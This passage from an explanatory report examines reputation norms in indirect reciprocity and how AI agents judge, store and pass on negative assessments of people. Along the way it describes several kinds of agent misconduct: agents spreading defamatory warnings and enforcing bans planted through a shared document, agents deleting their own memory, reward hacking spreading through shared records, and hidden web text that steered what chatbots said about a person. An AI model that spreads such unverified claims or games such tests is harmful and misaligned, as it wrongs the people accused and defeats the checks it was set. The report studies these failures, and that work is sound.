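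How far this goes depends on the norm. These are the ratings that Dan gets from two observers who disagree about Carol:

| Norm | Dan helps Carol | Dan refuses Carol |
|---|---|---|
| **Image scoring** | both rate him good | both rate him bad |
| **Simple standing** | both rate him good | they disagree |
| **Shunning** | they disagree | both rate him bad |
| **Stern judging** | they disagree | they disagree |

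Under image scoring, two observers who disagree about Carol still agree about the donor, because neither considers Carol's reputation. Under simple standing, they agree about the donor if the donor helps her. Under shunning, they sometimes agree, but only that the donor is bad. Under stern judging, they always disagree about the donor.

The damage from stern judging is easy to calculate. Let *d* be the share of people about whom two observers disagree, and let *e* be the chance that exactly one of them misjudges a given act. After everyone has acted once more, the two disagree about a donor if they disagreed about the recipient and judged consistently, or if they agreed about the recipient and one of them slipped:

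new *d* = *d*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *d*)*e*.

The share of people two observers disagree about settles at one half, however small *e* is. If each observer misjudges 1% of acts, *e* is about 2%, and two observers who start in complete agreement will disagree about 17% of people after ten rounds and 43% after fifty. Uchida and Sasaki proved that unless everyone sees everything and nobody makes a mistake, each person ends up regarding a random half of the others as good.

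### The leading eight with private notes

Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, tested all eight norms under these conditions. Their main simulation had 90 players. A third used one of the leading eight norms, a third always helped and a third never helped. Each player saw 90% of the interactions, misread 5% of what they saw and kept a private list of ratings. After two million interactions, the results varied greatly between norms. Schmid (2021) reprints them in *Evolution of cooperation via (in)direct reciprocity under imperfect information*.

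Players using stern judging rated everyone at random, as Uchida and Sasaki had predicted. Under an even harsher norm called judging, they came to see everyone as bad, including themselves. Under L1, one of the most accurate norms, players considered 88% of their own kind good and only 7.5% of defectors. But under four of the eight norms, including stern judging and simple standing, players considered 31% to 50% of defectors good. Under these norms, a bad person who refuses to help another bad person gains a good reputation, so defectors can become good by refusing each other.

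Hilbe and colleagues then let players copy whichever strategy earned more, in a game where help gave the recipient five times what the helper gave up. Under those same four norms, defectors took over almost completely. Players used the most successful norm, consistent standing, 89% of the time, but cooperation rarely exceeded 65% because players following that norm kept mistakenly refusing to help one another.

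The researchers also traced the effects of a single wrong rating when nobody makes another mistake. Under four of the eight norms, the group always returned to full agreement. Under the other four, it could split permanently into two camps whose members considered their own camp good and the other bad. Under stern judging, one wrong rating led on average to one further refusal.

*Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* attributes the differences in speed of recovery mainly to how each norm rates a good person who helps a bad one. In Hilbe and colleagues' mathematical analysis of a single wrong rating, recovery is fastest under the four norms that count such help as good. This makes sense, because under the other norms, anyone who helps a person with an undeserved bad name loses standing with everyone who believes the mistake.

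Later work has mostly confirmed the pessimistic picture. In *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity*, Perret, Krellner and Han (2021) searched all possible rules of their type under private assessment. Many were stable when nobody made errors, but none were once errors occurred. Okada, Sasaki and Nakai (2017) reported a more hopeful finding in *Tolerant indirect reciprocity can boost social welfare through solidarity with unconditional cooperators*, where people who judge could coexist stably with people who help everyone. Hilbe and colleagues also found such mixtures under three of their norms, but defectors could still invade under two of those three.

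In Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's model, everybody behaves by the same rule and is equally prone to error. Yet under simple standing and image scoring, some people at any moment have a good name with most others and some with only a few. Those with bad names are no worse than the rest, but have been unlucky in whom they met and who misread the encounter. Agents in the Avalon games similarly seem to have earned their reputations partly from the roles they drew.

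### Forgiving, averaging and gossiping

Generosity is an obvious remedy, since it works for tit-for-tat. Schmid, Shati and colleagues (2021), in *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, tried two versions on the leading eight. In generous assessment, an observer who would normally give a bad rating sometimes gives a good one instead. In generous action, a donor who would normally refuse sometimes helps. These are the results for L1 with 5% misreadings, when players forgave in 5% of cases:

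| | Own kind rated bad | Defectors rated good |
|---|---|---|
| **No generosity** | 11.6% | 7.5% |
| **Generous assessment** | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| **Generous action** | 10.9% | 7.4% |

Generous assessment made both kinds of mistake more common. If Ivy privately forgives a defector and Jack doesn't, they disagree about the defector, and so about everyone who deals with the defector. Ivy may think less of Jack for refusing to cooperate with someone she has forgiven. Generous action does less harm because everybody can see it, but it helped only a little, and high levels of cooperation still didn't evolve.

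Forgiveness works much better under generous scoring, a simpler norm that Schmid describes. Observers judge a donor only by the donor's last action, always approving of help and sometimes forgiving a refusal. Because they ignore the recipient's reputation, when one observer forgives a donor, this doesn't change how observers judge anyone else. Schmid and her co-authors proved that if everyone uses generous scoring with the right amount of forgiveness, nobody can gain by switching to another strategy, however sophisticated.

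Another remedy is to give each person a score instead of a single good or bad mark. Schmid also tested versions of the leading eight in which observers call someone good as long as their score stays at or above a threshold. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 5, that 3 or more counts as good, and that each bad mark takes off one point. Someone with a score of 5 then loses their good name only after three bad marks in a row. If one mark in 20 is a mistake, that happens by accident once in 8,000 times. But a real cheat with a score of 5 can also refuse to help twice and still be called good. In Schmid's simulations, scores helped four of the eight norms to spread and kept cooperation high despite considerable noise. None of those four made it too easy for bad players to regain a good name.

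Observers can also reduce their disagreements through gossip. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) use a simple model in which one randomly chosen person at a time adopts someone else's ratings. After an average of *t* copies per person, disagreement falls to e^(−*t*) of its original level, which is 37% after one copy and 5% after three. As disagreement falls, stern judging starts to work again.

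However, this kind of gossip makes people agree without making their opinions more accurate. Suppose that 90 people think well of Ann and 10 wrongly think badly of her. If they copy each other at random for long enough, they will all agree, with a 10% chance that they settle on the wrong verdict. On average, Ann can expect as much help as before the gossip, when one donor in ten would have refused her, but she now risks being refused by everyone.

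Gossip can also be slanted. Testori, Hemelrijk and Beersma (2022), in *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated*, simulated agents that told each new partner about their last one. When agents met at random and treated others as they expected to be treated, truthful gossip led to about as much cooperation as first-hand experience alone. Cooperation fell sharply when agents always reported that their last partner had defected, and also when they reported bad experiences truthfully but left out good ones. An AI agent whose memory favours emotional or negative entries might leave out good experiences in much the same way, even if everything it reports is true. However, the simulated agents believed whatever they heard, whereas people often discount a story from someone with a motive to tell it.

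Schmid found that successful strategies use information about third parties only when it is reliable enough, and otherwise rely on direct experience.

### Recovering a good name, or letting it lapse

Under the leading eight, people with a bad name can clear it only when it is their turn to be the donor. Murase and Hilbe studied norms that also change the recipient's reputation, for example by giving a good name, out of sympathy, to someone whom a donor has refused to help. Such norms can correct mistakes sooner. But norms that correct mistakes quickly need a higher ratio of *b* to *c* to remain stable, because losing a good name is less of a threat when it is easy to get back.

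Observers can also withhold judgement. *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* (Sasaki, Okada and Nakai, 2017) proposes a norm called staying, under which a donor's reputation doesn't change after a meeting with a bad recipient. If Jack wrongly thinks Carol is bad, his opinion of Dan stays the same however Dan treats her. Staying is one of the leading eight norms, and one of only three of them that kept up any cooperation in Hilbe and colleagues' simulations of private judgement.

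*Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (Kim and Murase, 2025) examines what happens when reputations lapse. In one case it considers, observers miss many of a donor's actions and keep the old rating until they see another. This doesn't affect whether cooperation is stable. If observers see only a quarter of actions, each action is a quarter as likely to affect the donor's reputation, but the resulting reputation lasts four times as long, so the two effects cancel out.

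In the other situation, a reputation often fades to "unknown". If a donor still knows the recipient's reputation with probability *q*, cooperation is stable only when *qb* > *c*, the same condition as at the start. Fading makes cooperation harder to sustain because defectors whose reputations have faded get help again. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, cooperation can be stable only if fewer than two thirds of reputations are unknown. In every fully cooperative norm that Kim and Murase found, donors help people whose reputation is unknown and earn a good reputation for doing so, which the researchers compare with "innocent until proven guilty".

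The model assumes that everyone agrees on reputations and that mistakes are extremely rare, so it measures the harm of letting reputations fade but not the benefits. Someone with an undeserved bad name, for example, would be refused half as often if half of all reputations were unknown.

Kim and Murase also let donors punish a bad recipient, giving up α of their own payoff to reduce the recipient's by β. Cooperation can then survive when donors know fewer reputations, as long as *q*(*b* + β) is greater than both *c* and α. With α = 0.5 and β = 4, donors need to know only one reputation in seven instead of one in three. But this works only when the reputations they know are correct. If observers often rate people wrongly, punishment can leave everyone worse off than if nobody cooperated.

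### How language models judge

Pires and colleagues tested which norms language models use. They gave 21 models 43,200 short stories in which one person, the donor, helps another, the recipient, or declines to. Each story described the recipient as someone the model had earlier judged good or bad, and the model had to judge the donor in one word, "good" or "bad". The stories varied in wording, in what the recipient needed, and in the gender and apparent cultural background of the names.

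Every model but one, Llama 2 7B, clearly distinguished between helping and refusing a good person. Llama 2 7B called almost everybody good. The models differed widely over how to treat bad people, as these examples show:

| Model | Donor rated good for helping a bad person | Donor rated good for refusing a bad person | Closest norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 96% | 14% | Image scoring |
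| GPT-4o | 100% | 69% | Simple standing |
| Gemma 2 27B | 46% | 1% | Between image scoring and shunning |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27% | 83% | Stern judging |
| Grok 2 | 72% | 51% | None |

(The methods section of the paper prints the same numbers for stern judging as for shunning. This is evidently a misprint, since the definition in words beside it matches the table of norms above.)

Most models fell between image scoring and simple standing. Within most families, the newer and larger models were closer to simple standing, meaning they were more likely to excuse someone for refusing to help a person with a bad name.

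The researchers then simulated 100 people who adopt a language model's verdicts and copy whichever behaviour is most successful. Help gives the recipient five times what the helper gives up. If everyone shares the same ratings, cooperation is about 96% under pure stern judging, 75% under simple standing, 51% under image scoring and 24% under shunning. Llama 3.3 70B was the only model whose norm brought cooperation close to the maximum. GPT-4o's norm resembles simple standing but led to less cooperation than that would suggest, because the model excused refusing to help someone with a good reputation about 20% of the time.

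With private ratings, the ranking of the models changed completely. Cooperation under Llama 3.3 70B's norm dropped to almost nothing, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's cruder norm kept it at a moderate level. A model that judges well when all agents read one shared file may therefore do badly when each keeps its own, so a developer needs to know how agents will store their ratings before choosing one.

Instructions changed the verdicts too. When Pires and colleagues told models that the goal was to maximise cooperation, all of them moved towards image scoring, which is sensible when ratings are private but not when they are shared. Asking a model to imagine itself in the donor's place had no consistent effect, and made Llama 3.1 8B harsher. Nearly all the models also judged donors somewhat differently depending on the gender and cultural background that their names suggested. The situation in the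 story affected the verdicts even more.

The simulation makes the strong assumption that everyone consults the same model and fully accepts its answer. The stories are also much simpler than real notes about people, and some models often wouldn't give a one-word verdict. Claude 3.7 Sonnet frequently replied that it had too little information, which is arguably the best answer. All 21 models are also old by the standards of late 2026, so the study is weaker evidence about how any current model judges than about how much norms can differ between models from the same company, as they did between Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

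### People who are judged but can't judge back

In all these models, everyone takes a turn in every role. Someone who refuses to help you today will need help later, and you or your friends will be among those who decide whether to give it. A customer and a company's agent don't switch roles this way, so several of the mechanisms that keep reputation fair stop working.

Models of reputation include a penalty for refusing someone unfairly. In Kim and Murase's analysis, a donor helps a good recipient because the resulting gain in reputation is worth more than *c*, the amount the donor gives up by helping. An AI agent needs no help from its customers, so it has nothing comparable to gain, and whether it treats a good customer well depends on its training and instructions. The company that runs the agent does have a reputation to lose, and angry customers can write reviews. But that pressure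 works best against open refusals, since customers may not notice a slightly worse answer.

Recovery is also harder. In the standard models, only the donor's name changes after a meeting, so someone with a bad name can restore it only by acting as a donor while others watch. A customer is nearly always the recipient, and someone who is only ever a recipient would keep a bad name forever under these rules. Real agents can revise a note after any message, so customers are not stuck, but no norm obliges an agent to treat a polite question in June as making up for an argument in March. Customers also can't deliberately try to put things right unless they know the note exists.

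The models leave out explanations and appeals as well. Giardini, Balliet and colleagues (2021) point out in *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation* that theorists usually assume information about people is public, reliable and honest. In real communities, people know that others try to manage their own reputations and damage those of rivals, and they weigh what they hear accordingly. Reputations also cover competence, warmth and much else besides willingness to help. Someone who hears an unfair story about themselves can give their own version, and listeners can ask who started it. A person whose name is in an agent's private file can give their version only if somebody tells them what the file contains.

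Stern judging produces the most cooperation among equals who share their ratings, but for a wrongly accused outsider it would be one of the worst norms agents could adopt. Suppose agents rated one another as well as the people they serve. Under stern judging or shunning, an agent that helped someone with a bad name would lose standing with the other agents, so even agents with no complaint against a wrongly accused person would have a reason to refuse them. Under image scoring or simple standing, any agent could help that person without penalty.

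## How a negative assessment of a person passes between AI agents

In the billing example, the same agent recorded "hostile" in March and gave a curt answer in June, so the customer could have avoided the record by going to another company. That doesn't work if agents pass the assessment to each other. One agent can send another a message about the person, or several agents can use the same memory store. An agent can also publish text that other agents find by searching the web, and developers may later train new models on that text. Researchers have watched agents warn each other about a person in messages, but the evidence that training has given a model a negative view of anyone is much weaker.

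### One agent warns another

The clearest case comes from the paper *Agents of Chaos*, for which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to make live agents misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw and had email accounts, memory files and access to Discord, a group-chat service. Two of them, Doug and Mira, used Claude Opus 4.6 as their model.

Natalie Shapira, the study's first author, separately asked Doug and Mira to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. Their owner then reminded both agents to check their email, and each posted a summary of its recent activity in a shared channel. After reading Mira's summary, Doug warned that Shapira was "running the same pattern on both of us". She had begun with a conversation about research, then asked for a list of files, then asked the agents to move some. Doug called this social engineering (manipulating someone into giving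 away access or information). Mira asked the owner for guidance and announced it would stop complying with Shapira's requests about files.

One agent thus warned another about a particular person without being told to. The warning was largely right, since the researchers call the episode "our attack attempt". But Shapira was taking part in an authorised test and meant no harm, which Doug could not have known. A bare verdict such as "Natalie is malicious" would have been wrong. Doug's list of her requests was accurate whatever her motives were, and it led to a narrow restriction that left Mira free to discuss research with her.

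It is unclear whether the warning had any lasting effect. The researchers found no entry about the new policy in Mira's memory files, so the policy was not yet a stance, and Mira may have complied again once the conversation was out of its context window.

The episode led Shapira to test whether an agent would also spread a false warning. In this experiment, mentioned earlier, someone impersonated the owner of Ash, an agent running on a different model, Kimi K2.5, and Ash emailed defamatory claims to its whole mailing list. Ash warned them about a man called "Haman Harasha", Hebrew for "Haman the Wicked", the villain of the Book of Esther. According to the label on the published log, Ash contacted more than 52 agents. Within minutes, several people who had received the message wrote to Shapira to ask about it.

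Doug based its warning on its own dealings with Shapira, whereas Ash passed on a claim about someone it had never dealt with. Neither case shows how often agents do this, because the researchers were looking for failures and had set aside OpenClaw's advice not to let untrusted people talk to an agent directly.

### Agents that gossip by design

Some researchers want agents to gossip, because it could let them cooperate without a central authority that keeps everyone's ratings. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for this, called ALIGN (Agentic Linguistic Gossip Network).

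Its main test is the donation game, with no two agents paired more than once. Only the donor and the recipient see whether the donor helped. The recipient then sends the whole group a message about the donor, in its own words and in one of five tones that range from praise to criticism. Each agent uses its language model both to write gossip and to decide whether to help. For each task, the model receives the public log of gossip and the agent's private memory of its own dealings. Every agent is prompted to pursue its own long-run payoff.

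Gossip can make helping worthwhile even for a selfish agent. Let γ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value of a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. Suppose that recipients report honestly and that donors help only those who have never refused anyone. A donor who refuses saves *c*. In the next round the same agent is a recipient, and it loses *b* because its new partner has read the gossip. Helping is therefore at least as good as refusing when

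γ*b* ≥ *c*, which means γ ≥ *c*/*b*.

This is the same threshold as for two players who meet repeatedly, with γ in place of the chance of another round. Meeting it makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because universal refusal is also stable. If every donor ignores the gossip, no single agent gains by helping. If everyone knows which round is the last, selfish agents refuse in that round, which removes the reason to help in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

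Zhu and colleagues set γ at 0.99 and ran the open-ended game five times with each of eight models. These are the shares of decisions in which donors helped:

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
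| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

Gossip helped every model, although the last three figures are uncertain because results varied a lot between runs. The runs were also short, with each agent making only four decisions as a donor. When the game had a known end, the models that reason at length before answering mostly refused to help even with gossip, as the theory predicts, while some chat models went on helping.

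When Zhu and colleagues replaced the gossip messages with a 1 or 0, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents had been told what the digits meant. Even then, several models did worse than with full messages. This fits the earlier finding that agents forgive more readily when they can explain themselves.

The researchers then added an agent that always refused to help and never gossiped. The others helped it less and less as they met it and told each other about it.

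They also tested false gossip, using two colluding agents that praised each other, invented complaints about everyone else and never helped. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more on average than the colluders. The ordinary agents compared the gossip with their own experience, discounted the invented complaints and stopped helping the colluders. However, the average doesn't show whether a lie harmed any individual agent. If nine ordinary agents do well and a tenth loses all its partners because of a lie, the group may still earn more on average than the colluders.

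The targets of gossip in ALIGN were other agents. They could repair their reputations in ways that customers can't, because they took turns as donors and could read the gossip about themselves. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that such systems could be used to "unfairly ostracize individuals" and call for ways to verify what agents share.

Agents could also learn to gossip in ways that benefit themselves. In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated learner, which was not a language model, to choose whom to help and how to rate others solely to maximise its own total payoff. It came within 1% of the payoff from full cooperation, so self-interest also served the group in that setting. But the goal did not reward accuracy, and the same method would favour false ratings in a group where they raised the learner's payoff.

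### Shared memory

An agent can pass on a negative assessment of a person without deciding to warn anyone, by writing it to a store that other agents read. For example, if a retailer's refund agent saves "hostile" in a customer's file, the retailer's delivery agent will also read it when it opens the file to look up the customer's address.

Agents don't always read what others have written, though. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) tested pairs in which one agent needed a value that its partner would write to a shared store. Joint success disappeared when the store was private. When it was shared, whether agents looked again after the partner's first entry depended on a single clause in the set-up. Of 100 agents running GPT-6 Astra with the clause, 99 looked again and all 99 read the entry, but none looked again without it. Memory systems that automatically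 search the store avoid this problem, but they would also deliver a negative note about a person to every agent whose search matched that person's name.

In a case described in *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server and to keep a link to the document in its memory file. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added a table of banned members with invented reasons, such as violence or privacy violations. When asked to enforce the bans, Ash removed several people from the server, including Shapira. It also sent the link to another agent without being asked. The researcher needed to write the accusations only once and could change them at any time for every agent that followed the link. Lin and colleagues' survey of memory security describes more generally how attackers can plant false memories that influence an agent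 long after the conversation in which it stored them.

Developers can limit what a store shares. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) proposes ShareMem, a system in which agents that work for different users pool what they have learned about doing tasks but keep each user's preferences private. This protects users from one another's agents, but it might not protect outsiders. For example, "Check this supplier's invoices twice" is a useful lesson about a task, but it is also an assessment of the supplier, who isn't one of the users whose preferences are kept private.

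### What the spread of cheating shows

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports the largest experiment on social influence among agents, which concerned cheating. Agents received programming problems in which correct code failed one faulty test. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, but agents could report the fault. Agents in teams could also open a shared record of their teammates' earlier submissions.

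Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

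This is strong evidence that a shared record can change what agents do, but it doesn't show that negative opinions of people spread between agents, because no agent in the experiments formed an opinion of anyone. The record contained code that solved the agents' problem, so they had a reason to copy it no matter who wrote it. That reason doesn't apply to a note that calls a customer hostile, because the note doesn't help an agent finish its task.

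An agent's stance toward a person depends on written notes and has to survive a change of task, and the influence also faded in the conditions most like these. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figure was 39%, hardly above the 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem.

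Vaid's results on warnings are more relevant to gossip. When an honest teammate posted a message that named the faulty test and the rule, the number of agents that cheated fell from 54 of 84 to 18 of 84. A message from the cheater recommending the cheat made no difference. Agents can evidently act on another agent's warning, but the agents in this experiment could examine the test themselves, whereas an agent warned about a customer usually has only the warning.

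### Kevin Roose and the chatbots

In February 2023 Kevin Roose, then a technology columnist at The New York Times, talked for two hours with Microsoft's new Bing chatbot. It called itself Sydney, described fantasies of hacking and spreading misinformation, declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. The newspaper put the exchange on its front page, and Microsoft soon restricted the chatbot. Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, reported that Sydney had unsettled other users months before Roose's conversation.

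Friends and readers later sent Roose screenshots of other companies' chatbots being rude about him. *AI Gossip* (Krueger and Osler, 2025) describes some of them. Google's Gemini wrote that his "focus on sensationalism can sometimes overshadow deeper analysis". Meta's Llama 3 wrote several paragraphs accusing him of manipulating Sydney, and ended with "I hate Kevin Roose".

The usual explanation is that developers trained later models on web data full of articles and discussions about Sydney, and the models learned to associate Roose with the downfall of a chatbot. Krueger and Osler report that AI researchers, including some who had worked on Bing, thought this likely. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has shown that training data was the cause.

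Other explanations fit the same screenshots. A chatbot with web access could have found the articles when someone asked about Roose, even if it had learned nothing about him in training. A question like "How do you feel about Kevin Roose?" prompts a model to play a character with feelings, and a chatbot that resents the man who exposed Sydney makes a good story. People were also more likely to send him a hostile answer than a dull one.

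Researchers could have separated these explanations by turning off web search and asking the same models about other technology columnists. They could also have asked models whose training data ended before February 2023. The most direct test would be to train two small models on the same text, but leave the Sydney coverage out for one of them.

The case is even weaker evidence that chatbots passed an opinion to one another. Krueger and Osler call it "bot-to-bot gossip", partly because, as far as they know, no person had accused Roose of sensationalism or of manipulating Sydney, so they infer that the accusations must have started with the bots. However, these are common complaints about journalists, and it is hard to be sure that nobody on the web had made them about Roose. A model could also have invented them after learning only that his article had caused trouble for a chatbot. If training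 data was the cause, people probably wrote most of that data.

Roose then tried to improve his reputation with the chatbots, and the result gave better evidence about the role of search. According to The Decoder's *New York Times writer exposes how AI models can be fooled*, he added invisible white text to his personal website telling AI models to portray him favourably. Within days, chatbots were praising him and leaving out the negative coverage unless asked. Developers take much longer than that to collect data and train a new model, so if the hidden text caused the change, the chatbots must have found it by searching.

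Roose couldn't rule out a coincidence. As a check, he had also hidden a claim on his website that he had won a Nobel Peace Prize for building orphanages on the moon. A chatbot that repeated this would almost certainly have got it there, since nobody else would have written it. Roose writes on the site that the attempt "worked, sort of."

A search result can change a chatbot's answer about a person within days, as apparently happened with Roose and as had happened when Bing looked up Marvin von Hagen, the student who had published its instructions. Anyone who can publish a web page, including the person's enemies, can influence the answer this way. An association learned in training would take longer to appear, but it would then be present in every copy of the model, even where the agent has no memory or web access.

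### Gossip without a reputation to lose

Krueger and Osler argue that chatbots gossip even though they are not conscious. They give examples from 2023 in which ChatGPT invented damaging claims about people, including that an Australian mayor had gone to prison for bribery. It also accused the legal scholar Jonathan Turley of sexual harassment, citing a Washington Post article that didn't exist. An agent can therefore start a false rumour as well as repeat one.

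"AI Gossip", a paper by Joel Krueger and Lucy Osler, expects gossip between bots to be worse than gossip between people and calls it "feral". A person who tells an absurd story about a colleague loses credibility, so human gossip has to stay plausible. This risk doesn't restrain bots, so their stories could become more extreme each time they pass from one bot to another.

The experiments only partly support this. In ALIGN, most models discounted invented complaints when they could compare them with their own experience, and agents also had reputations to lose. Ash had neither protection and sent out an urgent warning about a biblical villain. Agents rarely have their own experience of a stranger, so Ash's situation is more common for gossip about people. But no experiment seems to have passed a story about a person through a long chain of agents to measure whether it becomes exaggerated.

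### Counting one report three times

Even when nobody exaggerates, repetition can make a weak accusation look strong. Suppose 2% of a company's customers are abusers, and its agent reports half of the abusers but also mistakenly reports a tenth of the honest customers. An abuser is then five times as likely to be reported as an honest customer, so a report multiplies the odds of abuse by 5, from 2:98 to 10:98. That is a probability of about 9%, just under the 10% threshold for refusal worked out earlier.

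Now suppose that two other agents read the report and save it in their own words. A fourth agent finds all three notes. If it treats them as independent, it multiplies the odds by 5 three times:

2/98 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 250/98, or a probability of about 72%.

The agent refuses the customer, although it has no more evidence than it had with one note. Counting the report twice would already give 34%.

In a group of 1,000 customers, the first agent reports 10 of the 20 abusers and 98 of the 980 honest people. Copying those reports doesn't change who is on the list, so about 91% of the people the fourth agent refuses are honest. If three agents had assessed everyone independently, all three would have reported only about one of the 980 honest people, and a 72% probability of abuse would have been correct.

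Agents can make this mistake without copying each other, since agents that run on the same model tend to misread things in the same ways. Doug and Mira came close to this when someone emailed both of them, claiming to be their real owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents correctly rejected the email, and one of them called their agreement "good redundancy". But both had relied on the owner's Discord account to confirm that the account itself was safe, so the second agent's opinion added very little to the first's.

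An agent can avoid counting copies of the same report as separate evidence if every note records its provenance (who made the claim, when, and on what evidence). Lin and colleagues describe a proposed defence against what they call "manufactured corroboration". It ties a claim's authority to its authenticated origin, so summarising or repeating the claim doesn't add authority. The method depends on software labelling origins correctly. It also can't detect when two agents make the same mistake because they run on the same model, so developers would also need to record which model made each assessment.

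### When every agent refuses the same person

Krueger and Osler warn that AI gossip could put people on a "soft" blacklist, where they lose jobs, loans or flats without ever learning why. If many companies use the same model or the same shared notes, they will make mistakes about the same people, even if the agents are no less accurate than usual.

Suppose that a million honest people each apply to five companies, and that each company's agent wrongly refuses 5% of them.

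| | Agents make unrelated mistakes | Agents make the same mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| **Refused by at least one company** | about 226,000 | 50,000 |
| **Refused by all five** | fewer than 1 | 50,000 |

Each company has the same error rate in both columns, so a company that checks only its own agent would notice no difference. Fewer people are ever refused when the agents share mistakes. But someone refused by only one of the five companies loses an afternoon and applies elsewhere, while someone refused by all five gets nothing, so the second column is much worse for jobs, housing or insurance.

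Real agents would fall somewhere between the columns. Two companies that use the same model may give it different instructions and records, and a model's answers vary from run to run. Sharing notes moves agents towards the second column even if their models differ. Agents that also judged one another by a norm like stern judging would move further in that direction, because helping someone with a bad reputation would harm an agent's own.

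Most people would find it hard to discover that this was happening to them. Roose learned what chatbots wrote about him because his readers sent him screenshots. A job applicant rejected by five agents would see the rejections but not the assessment the agents shared.

Never sharing warnings also does harm, because a fraudster can then cheat each company in turn. *Agents of Chaos* shows how much damage can follow when even a single agent loses access to its own suspicions. The agent, Ash, had become suspicious of a researcher who kept asking for other people's private information, and refused to deal with them. The researcher then took the display name of Ash's owner and opened a new private channel, where Ash couldn't see its earlier suspicions. Ash obeyed an instruction to delete its own memory files. A warning attached to the researcher's permanent user number, which doesn't change with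 the display name, could have prevented this.

Whether sharing does more good than harm depends on how accurate the reports are and what agents do with them. Take the 1,000 customers again, and suppose that the first company shares its reports with four others, each of which then gets one request from every customer. As before, serving an honest customer is worth 1 and serving an abuser costs 9. Asking for confirmation costs an honest customer 0.1 and stops half of the abusers. These are the total gains or losses for the four companies and their honest customers, compared with ignoring the reports:

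| Response to a reported customer | 10% of honest customers reported | 1% of honest customers reported |
|---|---|---|
| **Ask for confirmation** | +141 | +176 |
| **Refuse** | −32 | +321 |

With the less accurate reports, refusing does slightly more harm than good, because a report means a 9% chance of abuse, which is below the 10% threshold for refusing. Asking for confirmation is worthwhile in both columns. So a shared warning can be useful even when it is too weak to justify a refusal, provided the agents receiving it treat it as a reason to check.

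The totals also count four refusals of one person as no worse than one refusal each for four people. With the less accurate reports, all four companies turn away the same 98 honest customers, which accounts for all 392 lost dealings.

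## How a stance fades, is corrected or is forgiven

Suppose the customer from the billing case complains in July, and the company discovers that it did charge them twice. An employee deletes the word "hostile" from the customer's file. By then the software may have merged the word into a summary, another agent may have copied it, and a model can still read the transcript of the argument and judge the customer again. If any of these records survives, the customer may get another curt reply in August.

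### Letting a record expire

Most negative records about a person should count for less over time, because people change and quarrels stop mattering. The Seattle crows scolded people wearing the mask less as birds died and the wearers did no further harm. An agent's stored note loses influence over time only if a developer designs it to.

Many systems let old entries fade by ranking them lower in searches. Ding and colleagues describe this as changing what the agent retrieves without erasing the entry, so a question about the person can still bring it back. Lin and colleagues warn that rules that favour recent or frequently used entries, as the scoring formula from *Generative Agents* does, can preserve harmful entries while discarding legitimate ones.

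An expiry date is stricter. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes a version in which an expired record can no longer guide what the agent does, and remains available only for audits and questions about the past. The expiry period has to run from the event, not from the last time the software read or edited the note. Summaries need the same limit. If the software writes a summary in May that mentions the argument in March, and the summary expires later than the March note, the agent can still act on the argument after the note has expired. To prevent this, the software would have to rebuild the summary when the note expires, or give the summary the same expiry date.

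No single expiry period suits every record, because a mood can be out of date within hours while evidence of a forged invoice may be useful for years. Guo and colleagues interviewed one user who was happily singing karaoke when their AI companion asked "are you okay?" because of a low mood two days earlier.

### Keeping a record but ignoring it

A developer could also keep a record and rely on the model to ignore it when it is irrelevant to the question. An old argument about a bill might matter when an agent is deciding who should phone the customer, but not when it is explaining a tariff.

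*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chat assistants can make this distinction. It gave 18 models questions, each with 4 to 16 memories about the user. In 200 cases, memories from one part of the user's life could leak into the answer to an unrelated question. In another 200, the user's stored beliefs or self-image could draw the model away from an objective answer. A further 100 cases checked whether the models still used helpful memories.

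The median model failed in 53% of the leakage cases and 98% of the belief cases. GPT-5.2 did best, failing in 4% and 59% respectively, but it did not make full use of helpful memories in 23% of cases. A common failure was applying the user's traits to other people in the question.

Ordinary users would see far fewer failures, because the researchers searched for combinations that made several models fail and counted a case as failed if any of three answers was bad. If every answer were equally likely to fail, a failure rate of 22% per answer would be enough to produce the 53%.

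Filtering the memories before the model saw them reduced failures, but it also removed helpful memories. A strict filter based on similarity to the question reduced average leakage failures from 50% to zero and belief failures from 88% to 14%, but it raised failures to use helpful memories from 20% to 97%. When a language model chose the memories instead, leakage fell only to 31% and belief failures hardly changed, but far fewer helpful memories were lost.

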